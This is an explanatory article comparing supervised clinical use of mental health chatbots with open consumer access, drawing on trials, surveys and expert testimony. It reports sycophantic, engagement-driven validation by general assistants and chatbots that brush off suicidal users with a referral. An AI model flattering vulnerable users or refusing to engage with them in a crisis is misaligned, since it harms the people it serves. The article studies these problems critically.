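# Mental health chatbots: supervised clinical use or open consumer access

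## Two kinds of chatbot and two ways of offering them

Mental health chatbots are computer programs that converse, usually by text, with people who want help with depression, anxiety, loneliness or other psychological difficulties. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Woebot, Therabot and Ash, are designed to deliver mental health treatment or support. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are designed for any task, but many people also confide in them. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized neither kind for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

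Clinicians, companies and lawmakers disagree about how people should get access to these programs. Some want to limit mental health use to clinical deployment, in which a health service screens users, offers the chatbot for a stated condition, sets a course of use and has a person oversee it. Others want to keep open access, in which anyone can talk to a chatbot at any time, for any purpose, without screening or a clinician. Psychiatry faces a similar choice with psychedelic drugs. Many researchers believe the effects of these drugs depend heavily on the user's state of mind and surroundings. If the same is true of chatbot conversations, how a chatbot is offered could matter as much as the software.

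### How a chatbot produces a reply

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree. It opens with a prewritten message, perhaps asking how the user slept. The user taps a button or types a few words, and the software matches the answer to a branch of the tree and sends the text stored there. Someone who answers "badly" might get a few lines on worry and sleep, then an exercise in writing down an anxious thought and looking for evidence against it. This exercise comes from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which most of these programs draw on. Because every message is written in advance, a clinician can read them all before a conversation starts. The software can still match a typed message to the wrong branch, however, and send advice about sleep to a person who has just disclosed something grave.

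A language model generates each reply as it goes instead of retrieving a stored one. It takes in the conversation so far, along with any hidden instructions from the developer, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. After "That sounds", for example, it might give "hard" 60 percent, "really" 25 percent, and thousands of alternatives the rest. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A different pick early on can change the rest of the reply. Developers can make the program always pick the most likely word, so that the same conversation usually gets the same answer, but they still can't list the answers to everything users might type. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, concludes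 that careful writing of content, which kept the older scripted programs mostly manageable, can't by itself make generative chatbots safe.

Developers who build a therapy chatbot on a language model therefore try to narrow what it is likely to produce. Twelve of the 21 studies reported fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples so that its probabilities shift toward them. Therabot's developers fine-tuned two openly available models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, on CBT transcripts that experts had curated. They also added a safety classifier, separate software that screened users' messages for the language of crisis. A generative version of Woebot restricted the model further. It first searched a library of vetted material, used the model only where the library had no adequate answer, and filtered every response. Hybrid systems like this one are fully predictable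 only when they use scripted text. Another hybrid that Olisaeloka and colleagues describe did so when it detected a high-risk topic, bypassing ChatGPT and sending a prewritten message that pointed to crisis lines.

A purpose-built chatbot can be a general model with detailed instructions and no fine-tuning. HopeBot, which screens people for depression, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo without extra training. Its instructions covered which questions to ask, in what order, and how to score the answers.

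A general assistant generates text word by word in the same way, but it is not designed to provide therapy. Its developers train it further to give answers that people find helpful across all kinds of tasks, and they add their own guardrails. The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2026) describes such systems as "optimized for conversational fluency and engagement" and contrasts these goals with clinical accuracy and patient safety. One by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. GAO notes that there is no universal way to turn it off, so companies have to adjust training signals and hidden instructions, and users have to change their own settings or prompts.

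The label "purpose-built" indicates only what a chatbot's makers intended. The Society for Digital Mental Health writes that such models *should* rest on clinical expertise and safety-oriented design, which is a standard and not a finding about the products on sale. GAO cites developers as the source for its statement that these chatbots learn from mental health data.

The scripted kind came first. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked key words out of a user's typing and turned them into open-ended questions, like a Rogerian therapist, who reflects a client's words back and gives little advice. Weizenbaum later argued against using chatbots to treat mental disorders (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*). Woebot followed in 2017, offering CBT lessons through a scripted chat.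 Its developers tested it in a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI had not designed it for therapy, but it could respond to whatever a user typed. In interviews cited in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), some users found generative chatbots more flexible and more personal than earlier scripted apps.

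### Product and arrangement

What a chatbot is and how people get it are separate matters, and crossing them gives four combinations.

| | Structured (clinical deployment, or a trial that resembles it) | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-built chatbot** | The Therabot trial | The Ash app |
| **General assistant** | ChatGPT on a schedule inside a trial | ChatGPT at home |

In the Therabot trial, researchers chose the participants, set the length of treatment and followed everyone with questionnaires. Ash is also a chatbot for mental health support, but a person can download it and start talking without seeing a clinician. Researchers have also tested ChatGPT, a general assistant, in a trial with scheduled sessions, which gave its users much of the structure that Therabot's users had. Outside a trial, people can use ChatGPT at home at any hour to talk about anything.

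Most public argument compares purpose-built chatbots such as Therabot, used under clinical supervision, with ChatGPT used at home, and the research literature has a similar tilt. Diel and colleagues point out that existing reviews of benefit mostly cover structured deployment, typically with clinical oversight or with chatbots specific to mental health. Much of the reported harm, including the cases involving suicide and delusions, comes from people using general assistants on their own initiative and without oversight. Because the two bodies of evidence differ in supervision as well as in the type of chatbot, and usually in the users too, the better record of purpose-built chatbots may not be due to the chatbots alone. Varadarajan and colleagues observe that trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions, who remain free to use ChatGPT.

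The possible explanations call for different rules. If the product makes the difference, the sensible policy is to steer people toward purpose-built apps, and letting them download one freely would do little harm. If supervision makes the difference, an unsupervised therapy app may be nearly as risky as an unsupervised general assistant, and a clinic could use ChatGPT with reasonable safety. The two may also interact. For example, a chatbot's built-in safeguards might matter a great deal when nobody is supervising and hardly at all when a clinician reads the transcripts.

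Separating the effect of the chatbot from the effect of how it is offered requires comparisons that vary one at a time. Comparing Therabot in a trial with ChatGPT in a similar trial varies the chatbot and holds the arrangement roughly constant. Comparing ChatGPT used on a schedule with ChatGPT used at home varies the arrangement, provided similar people take part in both. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because a trial normally combines screening, a stated condition, a timetable and monitoring by a researcher, and a good result doesn't show which of these was responsible.

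People have to seek out Ash, so its makers can screen them with questions when they first arrive. With a general assistant, there may be no natural point for screening. Varadarajan and colleagues describe how people can start disclosing their emotions in a tool they already use for writing or everyday questions, without deciding to seek a mental health service.

### How many people use chatbots this way

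GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a matching result from a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in that age range. In November 2025, 19.2 percent said they had turned to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8 percent, had received counseling from a professional. About 43 percent of the chatbot users, or some 8 percent of the whole age group, did so at least monthly, and 63 percent of users had told nobody about it.

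Surveys differ on how many adults use language models for mental health support because they sampled different groups. Diel and colleagues give a range of 24 to 48.7 percent. The high figure comes from Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025), which surveyed 499 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them reported an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a language model. About half had used one for mental health support, but the survey can't show that half of Americans, or even half of Americans with depression, do so.

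*Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* surveyed a sample of US adults matched to the population on age, sex and race, and found that 24 percent used general-purpose models for their mental health. According to the paper, the sample probably contained too many enthusiasts for new technology. After a conservative correction, the estimate falls to 13 to 17 million American adults, or 5 or 6 percent.

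The best recent estimate for adults is below the range. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. It found that 16 percent had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28 percent of those aged 18 to 29. This use includes a good deal of looking things up. Only 9 percent of adults had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion, the use that most resembles therapy.

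Narrower samples give higher figures. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health help from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These figures don't contradict KFF's 16 percent, because they cover only people who already use AI. Users in distress are a minority of adults, but they are the group that matters most for safety.

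### How a trial measures benefit

Most trials in this field measure symptoms by questionnaire. The PHQ-9, for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks, on symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a maximum of 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms on both, and clinicians commonly treat 10 as the threshold for moderate symptoms. Both questionnaires rely on people's own accounts of how they feel, which affects the choice of comparison group.

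Researchers use an effect size, written *d*, to compare trials with different questionnaires. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Take an invented trial. Two groups begin with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. One uses a chatbot for eight weeks and ends at 9. The other sits on a waitlist, getting nothing during the trial and the chatbot afterwards, and ends at 13. If the standard deviation is 6 points, then

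d = (13 − 9) / 6 ≈ 0.67

which is a respectable result. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 75 percent of the waitlist.

Now run the trial again with an active comparison, meaning that the second group also gets something to do, say a self-help booklet and a weekly check-in. The chatbot users again go from 15 to 9. The booklet group ends at 11, and

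d = (11 − 9) / 6 ≈ 0.33

The chatbot has done exactly as well as before, and its effect size has halved.

People tend to enroll when they feel unusually bad, and many would return to their normal state without treatment. Comparison with a waitlist accounts for this improvement, but not for the benefits of attention, a daily routine, or the belief that one is finally being treated. The chatbot group gets these benefits in addition to any effect of the chatbot itself. Waiting may also hold people back, because someone who expects treatment in eight weeks has a reason to put off seeking help elsewhere and may be disappointed at being assigned to wait. Participants also know which group they are in, which may influence how they report feeling, and those reports are the trial's outcome measure.

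A waitlist trial is useful for people who would otherwise get no care, because it tests whether a chatbot is better than waiting, their realistic alternative. It is much less useful for choosing between products. Anyone deciding between Therabot and the ChatGPT app already on their phone needs a trial in which the comparison group uses ChatGPT.

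## The case for clinical deployment

Supporters of clinical deployment want chatbots that treat mental illness to meet the same standard as a new drug for depression. Before selling the drug, a company has to say what it treats and show that it works. The company then has to keep watching for harm once patients are taking it, and the doctor who prescribes it is responsible for that decision. Most supporters accept the software itself but object to offering a treatment to anyone who opens an app, when nobody knows who that person is or finds out what happened to them.

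### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the people who talk to chatbots about their mental health are ill.
2. A chatbot's errors can do them grave harm.
3. Users cannot reliably tell good help from bad.
4. Society controls other treatments that have these features.

Therefore society should control chatbots that people use as treatment.

Hardly anyone disputes that some users are ill. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, testified to Congress in November 2025. *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* (Torous, 2025) cites OpenAI's own estimate that over a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. But many other users are only sad or stressed, and screening meant for people who are ill would delay their access too.

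In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an interview on the podcast What's Your Problem?, Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who leads the Therabot project, gives an example of a grave error. A general model will usually try to help someone who says they want to lose weight, even if that person has an eating disorder and is already dangerously thin. The same advice might be fine for another user, but the model lacks a fact about this one that a screening interview would probably have revealed. It is harder to say how often such errors injure people, partly because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as injury. Torous told Eck (2026), in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*, that everyone agrees suicide is the worst outcome, but that lesser harms have no clear definitions, so regulators struggle to hold companies to account.

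Users may also trust a product that doesn't deserve it. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a persona on the website Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counselor who had worked in therapy since 1999. Users were told only in a small line at the bottom to treat everything it said as fiction. Torous interviewed a patient on a locked psychiatric ward whose chatbot had kept encouraging them. "It told me I was doing really well," the patient said. In a survey cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, 80 percent found ChatGPT an effective alternative to in-person therapy, but that figure measures satisfaction, not recovery. The argument that users can't judge these products has limits, because trials rely on the same users to report their symptoms. Still, a person can know that they slept badly without knowing whether the advice they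 got about it was good.

Vaile Wright, who heads health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, described a close precedent to the FDA's advisers in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Software that claims to treat a disorder, known as a digital therapeutic, goes through FDA review and then needs a prescription or order from a licensed provider. But other kinds of help are less restricted. The association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) notes that most American states don't regulate the word "therapist". Self-help books are sold without a prescription. The comparison with other treatments is therefore not straightforward, because chatbots have something in common both with the drugs and licensed professionals that society controls tightly and with the helpful talk that it mostly leaves alone.

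Which comparison fits is partly a value judgment, but studies can test whether users are ill, how often errors harm them and how well they judge quality. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that control prevents more harm than it causes by keeping people from help. Studies can test this too.

### Engagement

The makers of general assistants also have commercial reasons to please users and keep them talking. The American Psychological Association compares the design of many language models to the infinite scroll of social media, which holds attention without aiming at any healthy result. Therapists sometimes have to challenge their patients. A chatbot that reassures on request can feed the compulsions of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may seek the same reassurance many times a day, and constant availability makes this easier. Dominic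 Candido, a psychologist in private practice, told Valley News (2026) that he takes patients' calls in emergencies but deliberately not for everyday questions, because he thinks round-the-clock access can create dependency.

Torous wants to change what companies compete on. Interviewed in Clegg's *Feasible but Fragile* (2025), he said that mental health apps had competed for clicks and engagement, which made them neither safer nor more effective. He called this "a race to the bottom". Enforceable standards would reward safety and results instead. He also saw the congressional hearing as a sign of "the end of AI exceptionalism in mental health". Clegg takes this to mean that AI will face the same scrutiny as other clinical tools, whether its makers built it for mental health or users turn to it for that purpose.

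But heavy use can't be the only complaint. In *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, a presentation to the FDA's advisers, Jacobson calls weak engagement the critical flaw of earlier digital therapeutics, since most people drop mental health apps within days. He counts it among Therabot's strengths that people used it for more than six hours on average. The Therabot team therefore has to explain why that much use is treatment with its chatbot but not with a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or partner.

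In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson told Hepburn that when a user says "I love you" to Therabot, it doesn't say it back but asks what makes them feel that way, much as a psychologist would. Therabot also encourages socially anxious people to face what they fear in gradually larger steps. This is tiring, and Jacobson suspects that people are less likely to overuse something that hard. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and first author of the Therabot trial, told Valley News that some participants were disappointed when the trial ended, and that the team builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study.

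The developers are describing their own product, and a general assistant could follow the same rules about affection. An ending would be harder to arrange with a general assistant, though, because users keep the app for everything else.

### Responsibility

During the Therabot trial, some participants described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections, and the chatbot gave them medical advice, something its makers had not intended it to do. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but staff who were reading the transcripts still contacted those participants and told them to see a physician. A person who asks ChatGPT the same question at home may get equally reasonable advice, but no clinician will follow up.

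Candido says the missing element is a fiduciary responsibility, a duty to act in the patient's best interests, and that "the app doesn't really have that". Companies tend to confirm this in their legal terms. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) reports that as of August 2025 no chatbot would accept medical or legal responsibility for therapy in patients with a mental illness. One company with a model made for therapy tells users in crisis that they may not use the service. Torous told Congress that some companies advertise help with "stress" rather than "anxiety" to stay just outside medical regulation, while their terms deny providing any psychiatric service. These products are purpose-built, so switching from ChatGPT to a therapy app would not fix the lack of responsibility, which comes from how companies offer the software.

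### What supporters propose

The American Psychological Association tells the public not to rely on general assistants or wellness apps for psychotherapy, because researchers have not agreed that these products can do what care requires, such as recognizing the limits of their own knowledge, reading nonverbal cues and assessing danger. It accepts them as "a supportive adjunct, not substitute" for people who already have a therapist. For products on the open market, it wants independent audits of safety and effectiveness before release and regular human review of a representative sample of conversations afterwards. Its advisory doesn't cover digital therapeutics that the FDA has approved, so it leaves room for a chatbot that passes the FDA's review.

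Torous asked Congress to decide which tools need clearance before sale, how companies should monitor them afterwards, and what evidence companies must show. He did not ask Congress to restrict chatbots to clinics, but he told Eck that some people "clearly should not be using AI chatbots", just as people at high risk of schizophrenia should avoid cannabis.

Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, wants the FDA to approve purpose-built products with expert-reviewed training data, several layers of safety testing, human oversight, and monitoring after release. However, he opposes making them available only through a clinician. He says that rule "sounds 'safe'" but would create a bottleneck and preserve the present shortage of care. He also opposes approval for one disorder at a time, because most patients have several and a generative chatbot can address them together.

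Others would keep the clinician involved, at least for some patients. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, the Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman proposes restricting chatbot use by people with psychotic disorders or a risk of suicide. Daniel Barron, another contributor, would have a professional decide whether a tool suits a particular task and patient. On this view, a chatbot that explains good sleep habits is like an interactive pamphlet, while one that diagnoses severe mental illness needs heavy supervision or may be unfit for independent use.

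Jacobson and Torous also disagree about whether chatbots should be built specifically for mental health. Jacobson's team first trained a model on posts from peer-support forums, and it answered a depressed user by talking about its own wish to die. A second model, trained on psychotherapy transcripts, replied "mm hmm" and soon traced users' problems to their parents. The team then wrote its own dialogues from treatment manuals. Clinicians rated fewer than 15 percent of the transcript model's responses as appropriate, compared with more than 85 percent after the team switched to its own dialogues. That is good evidence that training data mattered in the small models of the time, which predated ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that a purpose-built chatbot is better than a current general assistant. Torous told Eck that smaller models fine-tuned for mental health have no meaningful advantage in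 safety or performance over larger ones, and that general models may soon be both the safest and the most powerful.

Jacobson and Torous also disagree about the clinical evidence. Jacobson describes Therabot's effects as large. Torous testified that no well-designed, replicated research shows any chatbot meaningfully improving clinical outcomes, and remarked of one trial that "everything beats a waitlist control". If Torous is right, no product yet meets a strict standard of evidence, and restricting chatbots to clinical use under that standard would for now amount to banning them outside research.

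### Use outside the clinic

People will use general assistants whatever the rules for therapy chatbots are. Someone whom a clinic screens out can open ChatGPT the same day. Jacobson uses this to argue against narrow regulation, which he compares to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. If the FDA examines only the companies that apply for approval, it burdens developers who are open about treating illness, while makers of general assistants learn to avoid clinical claims and continue to serve far more people.

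Torous and Wright reply that regulators should look at how people use a product as well as what its maker says it is for. This would bring ChatGPT under some of the same standards as a therapy app. The answer is sensible, but it changes the proposal, because it would make open access safer without replacing it.

A more practical response is to bring patients' chatbot use into treatment. In the American Psychological Association's survey of over 1,200 psychologists, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, more than three-quarters said their patients discuss AI in therapy. The Association advises clinicians to ask about chatbots and agree with patients on when and how to use them. For instance, a patient with social anxiety might rehearse introductions with a chatbot before trying them with people. This helps only patients who have a clinician and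 are willing to talk about their chatbot use, and most of the young users in RAND's survey had told nobody about theirs.

### Whether software should conduct therapy at all

Some critics would reject a chatbot therapist even with every safeguard in place. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that people who talk of keeping "humans in the loop" assume too much. She asks "whether AI is an appropriate therapist at all", given that a chatbot has not lived a human life.

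In *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, Ranisch and Meier (2026) call the worry about such harms "a fear as old as ELIZA". Weizenbaum, who published that program in 1966, wrote in 1976 that no computer "can be made to confront genuine human problems in human terms". His statement opens *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), a critique in a journal of psychiatry and law. Better advice would not answer Weizenbaum's objection, because to him it matters that a program has never lost anyone, even if it might produce the right sentence about grief.

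In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan accept that chatbots may modestly reduce symptoms, but argue that the chatbots do this mainly by mirroring users back to themselves, without the two-sided engagement of therapy. Clinical supervision also adds accountability, because a licensed therapist works under a code of ethics, has to report certain dangers, and answers to a state board.

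A clinic could close much of the accountability gap by taking responsibility for the chatbots it offers. It could not supply the human relationship, and this is where the stricter position differs from the case for clinical deployment. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. Jacobson welcomes this because he thinks such a bond is how therapy works. The American Psychological Association regards relationships with AI as one-sided, whatever the user feels. Long trials against human therapists should show whether the lack of a human makes recovery weaker or shorter, but symptom scores cannot settle the disagreement if the human relationship matters for its own sake. Turkle would then have no reason to change position even if Therabot matched human therapists in a trial, although a supporter of clinical deployment would have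 good reason to approve it.

People will use general assistants anyway, which is a greater problem for the stricter position. Jacobson argues that outright bans, such as the one in Illinois, suppress academic and clinical work while leaving unregulated companion chatbots untouched. Users would then have only the unsupervised option. Defenders of legal limits can reply that a state may govern what professionals offer as therapy without policing private conversations. Vermont's new law, for example, requires a licensed professional to check any AI-produced mental health advice before a patient sees it. The law's sponsor told Valley News that it is "not to regulate companies".

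Turkle responds by asking what social conditions make a chatbot look like a solution to loneliness and depression. The Association doesn't share the blanket objection, but it makes a similar point about money. It says that putting unregulated consumer chatbots ahead of investment in human care would be "an abdication of our responsibility". More therapists would weaken the case for automated ones, but training and funding them takes years. In the meantime, people who can't get an appointment can still use ChatGPT.

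## The case for open access

The case for open access centers on people who can't get an appointment. Supporters compare a chatbot with what those people would otherwise have at two in the morning, which is often nothing. They also argue that talking about distress is ordinary conversation, that screening deters many people who need help, and that a safeguard built into a general assistant protects all its users. Few supporters defend access without limits, and even OpenAI accepts different rules for teenagers and people in crisis.

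### When the alternative is no help

A chatbot that is worse than a therapist can still be better than no care. Some who urge caution accept that many users have few other options. The American Psychological Association, for example, attributes the popularity of general-purpose chatbots partly to a shortage of providers and to a health system that discourages them from taking insurance.

But many users may have other help. Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, suggests that chatbots could overtake human therapists in 2026 as a source of psychological help. Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, also reports that the share of American adults in outpatient therapy has risen from 9.5 to 13.4 percent since the pandemic. Chatbots have spread over the same period. Without a chatbot, someone who uses both would still have a therapist but would have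 to wait for the next session.

The argument matters most in a crisis. Torous told Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, that a chatbot's usual answer to a suicidal user is "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, call this avoidance "unacceptable" and attribute it to developers' fear of liability. Some major chatbots readily answer a question about feeling less sad, but when the user is in greater danger they either refuse to engage or give a hotline number. A teenager describing distress for the first time may take the standard message as a brush-off and not try again.

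Kaveladze and colleagues propose modeling chatbots on the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom suicide prevention programs train to notice warning signs. A chatbot that detected these signs would ask directly about the danger and keep talking with the user while it made a referral. It would work out a realistic next step, such as rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that trained people are more reliable than it is, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

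The proposal covers adults and older adolescents only. It also suggests that governments shield developers from liability if the developers can show that they follow agreed guidelines. Half of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of the writing, and Microsoft, which sells a general assistant, would benefit from that shield. The proposal's larger weakness is its untested comparison with community helpers. Unlike a chatbot, a teacher usually knows the student and can go and find another adult.

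### Ordinary conversation and adult choice

People have long talked about their troubles with friends, clergy and barbers, who don't need a medical license to listen. Much chatbot use looks similar. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary for clinicians of an article in JAMA Network Open, describes most mental health use as everyday emotional conversation rather than explicit help-seeking. A rule that confined such conversation to clinics would have to define when ordinary talk, such as complaining about a boss, counts as treatment.

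OpenAI makes the argument from liberty. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Altman (2025), writes that the company's internal phrase for this is "Treat our adult users like adults". He gives the example that ChatGPT should not, by default, explain how to commit suicide, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. In a post that Futurism quoted the following month, Altman called giving people a lot of freedom in how they use AI "an important part of our mission".

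In the same post, however, Altman promises to treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. OpenAI's policy for users under 18 rules out discussion of suicide, even in fiction, and the company will try to reach the parents of a young user who has suicidal thoughts. It planned to estimate age from how a person uses ChatGPT and to apply the teenage rules when in doubt. This amounts to screening, although software does it after the person has started talking.

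Altman also wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer. That fits poorly with the claim that they are ordinary talk, because conversations with friends have no such protection. Doctors have this protection but also owe duties to their patients, and chatbot companies have so far declined to accept such duties. Unlike a friend, a company reaches a vast number of people through its chatbot and can change how it replies to all of them overnight. Governments could therefore let users say what they like and still regulate how companies design the chatbot.

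### Safeguards in the default product

A purpose-built chatbot protects only the people who choose to use it. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so improving the default model can reach many people who would never download a therapy app. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company, working with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent.

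OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that deals with danger that emerges gradually. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of risk, which ChatGPT can use to recognize that a request that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous from this user. In the company's tests of difficult cases, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent, or from 60 to 90. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that this safeguard does little to worsen the service for other users.

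Other safeguards depend on the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an adult can name one person for the company to alert. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do within an hour, and may send the contact a brief message without a transcript. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, praised the idea of choosing a trusted person in advance while keeping the user's autonomy. But the feature is optional, so it reaches only people who turned it on beforehand, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a person in crisis may find it hard to set up.

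### What users gain and where they draw the line

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK for about an hour each. All of them reported a diagnosis, such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, and used language models for support. Eighteen used ChatGPT, and 16 used a model at least once a day.

Eleven of the 20 people valued getting help immediately. One woman, facing a wait of four months or more for professional help, turned to AI because she "didn't have a person to speak to". Eleven also valued not being judged. One man told ChatGPT things he had held back from his therapist, and another found sexual anxiety easier to raise with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Some people liked typing at their own pace, and nine used a model to make sense of anxious thoughts, often by breaking a worry into steps.

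The same people thought the models were useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts or complicated social problems. They based these limits partly on their own experience of therapy, which many other users lack. Purohit and Heuer also excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who may find it harder to judge when to stop. They recruited current users, so they would have missed people who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience.

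These limits seem to conflict with the proposal to use chatbots as crisis helpers, but Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of Americans who had used a chatbot during a crisis, most of whom wanted as much help from it as possible. People may believe that a chatbot is wrong for a crisis and still turn to one when nobody is awake to help.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) is a six-month study of 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support at least weekly. All 18 gave an initial interview. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, recording when and why they used the chatbot and what happened. Seven joined focus groups, and eight gave a final interview.

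Most of these users had started with practical tasks, such as drafting emails, and drifted into personal matters. Most used the chatbot alongside other support, at hours when a therapist was unavailable or for worries that seemed too small or too shameful to bring to a friend. Several others had stopped therapy because of barriers such as cost, and one found even a reduced rate from the online therapy company BetterHelp too expensive.

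Participants described real support, but also dependence and one-sided validation, and they kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. Vecchione and colleagues attribute this partly to companies optimizing their products for engagement, with humanlike cues, agreement by default and few natural stopping points. A central update can evidently spread a fault as quickly as a safeguard. Vecchione and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation, a problem the company had not considered serious enough to block the launch.

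The argument from liberty is weaker when people choose a chatbot for lack of anything else, because their choice doesn't show that it is good for them. But taking it away would leave them with even less, and Vecchione and colleagues instead want companies held accountable for their designs and incentives. The study had 18 volunteers, so it can't show how common dependence is. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found a similar mixture of benefits and risks in Reddit discussions. Users valued constant availability, anonymity and not burdening anyone, but they also discussed dependency and the validation of delusions.

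### People who would avoid screening

A clinic's screening interview takes time, may cost money or leave a record, and requires the user to tell a stranger what is wrong. One of Vecchione's participants felt judged by real people "even though they're not judging". Another knew that loved ones would not mind, but said "you still don't want to be a burden". People like these may never go through a clinic to reach a chatbot, so screening could favor those already comfortable asking for help.

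Nobody in the interview or diary study had to pass such screening, so its deterrent effect is inferred from their reasons for avoiding other people. A few anonymous questions in an app would probably deter fewer people than a referral that goes into a medical file. Avoiding a medical file also has a drawback, because chat logs lack the legal protection of medical records. Vecchione and colleagues found that users often expected more privacy than the law gives them.

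### The same tests for every chatbot

An intermediate position would judge chatbots by how they behave, regardless of how they are marketed. In *Psychiatry’s Blind Spot*, Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill propose standards for every system based on a language model that may work as therapeutic support, "intentionally or not". Developers would have to show that the system detects a crisis and directs the user to help, test it on simulated suicidality and psychosis, state its purpose, and keep secure logs. Monitoring would continue after release to catch rare failures. Vinh and colleagues are not enthusiastic about open access, and they worry that people will let a general assistant do the thinking that therapy is meant to make them practice.

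Nelson, Kalinich and Torous (2026) titled an article in JAMA *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*. The Society for Digital Mental Health, by contrast, says it is critical to distinguish specialized models from general-purpose ones.

Test results show why the label is a poor guide. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), specialized research models such as SoulChat2 and Simpsybot were consistently worse than general models such as GPT-4o-mini at identifying a crisis, judging its severity and deciding when to escalate. The specialized models did relatively better only in supportive dialogue, so a model that sounds more like a therapist can also be more likely to miss an emergency.

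A commercial product, Ash, did much better. Its maker, Slingshot, found that it gave harmful responses 6 percent of the time in adversarial testing, compared with 42 percent for ChatGPT 5.2. Insel finds this unsurprising and compares using a general model as a therapist to "asking a Swiss Army knife to perform surgery". Slingshot was testing its own product, but both results came from giving the same test to the two kinds of chatbot, as the intermediate position requires.

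Independent organizations can test AI models on a large scale. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organization, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide.

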